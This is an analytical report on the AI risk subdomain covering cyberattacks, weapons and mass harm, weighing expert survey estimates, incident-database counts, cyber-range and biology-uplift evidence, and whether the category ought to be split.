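Experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, including 4.2. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore shows that experts think the risk can be reduced, but not which measures they had in mind.

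### Why the two figures cannot be added

Adding 21% and 21.5% would overstate the chance of a catastrophe from either subdomain, because the subdomains overlap and one event could count under both. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon.

If every catastrophe under 4.2 also counted under 7.2, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. It would be about 38% if catastrophes under the two subdomains were independent, and 42.5%, the maximum, if they could not both occur. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate, but they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, which suggests a figure below 38%.

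### Deaths and dollars in the same category

The financial threshold matters more for 4.2 than for most subdomains because cybercrime already costs so much. In pilot tests, the top level began at $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion after learning that existing damage exceeded the lower figure. The next level down still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls into no level.

Experts also seem to have read the threshold differently. One wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". The $20 billion figure is not in the scale, but $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, so this expert was probably adding up losses from many attacks. An expert who had a single enormous attack in mind would have given a much lower probability. The scale's wording supports the single-attack reading, since it describes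 the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

A few such readings could change the average substantially. If four of the 84 experts had been certain that accumulated losses would pass the threshold, they would have accounted for nearly five of the average's 21 percentage points.

Experts gave a single set of probabilities covering ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, so the 21% is not a forecast of mass death, and nobody can now work out how much of it refers to deaths. A long run of expensive ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment) could meet the survey's definition without killing anyone, even though "mass harm" in the subdomain's title suggests casualties. Axios opened its report on the survey with a one-in-five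 chance of harm that "could kill millions", although the definition later in the article includes financial loss.

### How far to trust the estimates

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". They recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and these specialists may worry more about AI than other experts do. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

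Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. This is partly because one tournament required 800 million deaths, while this survey required one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. The true figure could still be 2%, which would call for a different response from 21%.

The format may also have raised the estimates. Even with mitigations, experts gave all 24 subdomains, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. People who have to spread points over five boxes tend to put some in each, and a few points in the catastrophe box are enough to produce estimates like these.

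Another doubt is whether the estimates include harm that would have happened without AI. When Slattery (2026) announced the survey in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the answers would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. This objection is serious for cyberattacks, because criminals caused billions of dollars of damage before they had language models, and an attack in 2029 that involves AI might have happened without it.

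The survey is better evidence about priorities than about probabilities. When all 272 experts, including those who do not work on weapons or hacking, picked the three risks that concerned them most, subdomain 4.2 was the most common choice. That question had no financial threshold that experts could misread. But the exact order of the leading risks means little, because the interval for power centralisation (18%) overlaps most of the interval for 4.2.

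### Very few recorded incidents

The AI Incident Tracker gives a very different impression of the subdomain. It covers 1,600 reported events, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can contribute to, and a language model sorts the incidents.

The database's own page shows an earlier classification of 988 incidents. Of the 283 in domain 4, 193 are in fraud and 84 in disinformation and surveillance, which leaves about six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In the tracker's larger set, 97 of the incidents in domain 4 are not fraud. If the 84 disinformation and surveillance incidents are still classified that way, at most 13 belong to subdomain 4.2. The subdomain makes up less than 1% of reported incidents by either count, although 60% of source frameworks include it.

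The tracker also uses a language model to rate severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the scale, which has 13 kinds of harm and five levels. With about a dozen incidents at most, the severity profile of 4.2 would depend on a few cases. The scale rates each incident separately, so losses that build up over thousands of small attacks would not be rated as severe.

Low counts are weak evidence that little is happening. TIME reported that journalists cover only a subset of incidents, and that some of the incidents they cover never reach the database. Attacks and weapons are probably harder to count than most harms. A company may conceal a break-in, an army may classify its use of AI, and investigators can seldom tell from malicious code on a victim's computer whether a chatbot helped write it. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) notes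 that each incident is assigned only one risk domain. Even a reported case may therefore be counted under another domain, and a ransomware attack, for example, could easily be classified as fraud.

The Initiative says the language model's classifications agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. An error rate that hardly affects a count of hundreds of fraud cases could still double or halve a count of six in a smaller category.

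### Cyberattacks

Evidence of capability is strongest for cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over this cyber range, a simulated company network for staging attacks safely, in every completed run without human help. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and had not deliberately left a way in. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

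Models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended one until April 2026. The experts in the Delphi survey gave their final answers five months before that, so their 21% estimate does not reflect these results.

The test was easier than a real attack. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get around a developer's safeguards or use a model without them, and would face security staff who can disconnect machines. The result shows that the models can do the technical work, but not how often someone will use them for it or how much damage would follow.

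*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, observes that few published risk models explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm. The paper models only worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from computer to computer around the world in 2017. This narrow focus is sensible because stealing documents, demanding ransom and destroying data take different skills and do different amounts of damage. The same test score could therefore imply a large increase in one danger and a small increase in another.

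OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) records a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to break into systems and steal data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed it as an incident because of the unauthorised access and theft. This is the clearest case of actual use and harm in the subdomain, but the harm was espionage, which falls far below the survey's definition of catastrophe. Because the hackers had a state behind them, the campaign supports the claim that AI helps capable attackers do more, but provides little evidence about whether it turns beginners into attackers.

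One participant in the Delphi survey reported signs of that second effect from security tests on AI projects. According to this expert, criminals are building AI into toolkits that they sell as a service, and the tools write malicious code, find weaknesses and tailor attacks to their targets. If so, a buyer no longer needs to know how the attack works. This is one practitioner's observation, without figures, but skills could spread this way faster than one would expect from the incident counts.

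### Biological weapons

For biology, the main question has been whether AI lets untrained people do laboratory work that used to require training. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

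This trial is better evidence than a written test, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in handling materials, noticing when something has gone wrong and trying again. A model can answer exam questions about a procedure while its user still fails to carry it out. The trial found no significant difference, but with 153 people it could have missed a modest benefit, which could matter if millions of people have access to the model. It also tested only novices, and trained biologists might gain more or less from a model's advice.

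In its September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types of weapon. In November the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

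These assessments are compatible with the trial, because they concern models more than a year newer and because a company may treat a threshold as reached when it cannot rule the danger out. They are also a developer's judgements about its own products. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would be more informative than either the original trial or the assessments. The evidence for biology so far is about capability, and neither Hong and colleagues nor Anthropic documents an attack that someone carried out with AI's help.

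### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic's thresholds combine them with biological weapons, and the experiment that produced 40,000 candidate molecules did not go beyond designing them on a computer. Hong and colleagues' result is also hard to apply to chemical weapons, because growing living material and making a chemical require different practical skills.

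The definition of 4.2 includes radiological and nuclear weapons mostly because they are grouped with other weapons. China's TC260 framework warns about nuclear know-how but doesn't measure the risk. Building these weapons also takes more than knowledge. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and no language model can supply, and a radiological weapon needs radioactive material. Better advice could still help a state that already has the material, but that would make this more a problem of arms control than of public access to chatbots.

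The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) is similarly cautious about weapons in general. It finds that people can misuse civilian AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons systems, and notes that experts disagree about how likely and severe such outcomes are. SIPRI also raises a concern that the individual-attacker scenarios leave out. Governments can download openly released models without breaking any rules, and SIPRI says the open release of very capable models could affect how countries compete in military AI.

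### Autonomous weapons

There is little doubt that armed forces use AI, but it is much less certain how the systems perform and whom they harm. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that participants at a conference on AI and security regarded military use as "no longer hypothetical" and saw how armed forces would use the technology as the open question. Participants also raised concerns that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI, with consequences for civilians and for compliance with international law.

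Much military use of AI does not involve lethal autonomous weapons. When an AI system sorts satellite images or recommends targets to an officer, a person still decides whether to fire. Evidence that armies use AI therefore doesn't show how many weapons select their own targets, or how many people such weapons have killed. Investigators may be unable to tell whether software or a person made the final choice in a strike, and an army that knows has little reason to publish it.

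According to SIPRI, diplomats long discussed military AI mainly as a question of autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have paid more attention to military uses of AI in general, at the UN General Assembly and Security Council and in a separate series of summits. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not cover software that advises human commanders.

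### One category or several

The best argument for keeping 4.2 as a single category is that the same general-purpose model can help with both malware and pathogens, so a developer who screens users, monitors requests or protects a model from theft reduces both dangers. Saeri and colleagues make this argument for controls on the model itself. But they also include disinformation among the harms such controls would reduce, and the repository puts disinformation in 4.1. The same reasoning would therefore justify a category broader than 4.2.

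A second argument for grouping these harms is that they can share actors and intent. A terrorist group may not care whether it disables a hospital with code or with a toxin, and a regulator who studies the group's motives would want both in the same category. Many source frameworks are based on this reasoning. One entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces, under the heading "Violence/armed conflict", covers cyberattacks, security breaches and the development of lethal, biological and chemical weapons. The argument is much weaker for ransomware gangs and defence ministries, which share neither aims nor methods. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the subdomain ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals misusing tools anyone can buy.

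The argument for using several categories is that the evidence and remedies differ between them. In cyber, models pass the hardest available test and states have used them to steal data. In biology, the best trial found no significant benefit to novices, and it is already out of date. Nobody could infer either fact from a combined estimate of 21%, and that estimate would not help a government decide whether to spend money on hospital computers or laboratory security.

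The remedies, like the evidence, differ for each kind of harm. Defenders against cyberattacks can repair software and restore data from backups. The expert who thought AI-assisted attacks were already catastrophic compared them to earthquakes, which people cannot prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. Nobody can bring back people killed in an epidemic, so protection against biological weapons has to rely more on prevention, including control over dangerous materials. The governments that buy autonomous weapons would have to accept limits on them.

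Some organisations already treat cyber and weapons risks separately. OpenAI gives its models a specific rating for cyber risk, and Anthropic has thresholds specific to chemical and biological weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also separates CBRN from cyber risks, which makes it possible to trace each one's path from hazard to harm.

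Saeri and colleagues did not split the 24 subdomains because finer categories would have overburdened the experts, who already had to rate two scenarios, seven groups of actors and 14 economic sectors. They suggest studying variation within the most serious risks separately. Splitting 4.2 would also mean that the repository's coders had to decide where to place many mixed entries.

The team could avoid that problem by keeping 4.2 as it is and labelling each entry as cyber, CBRN, autonomous weapons or any combination of them. Users could then search for one kind of harm without missing entries that cover several. The subdomain has only about 75 entries, so labelling them would take little work.
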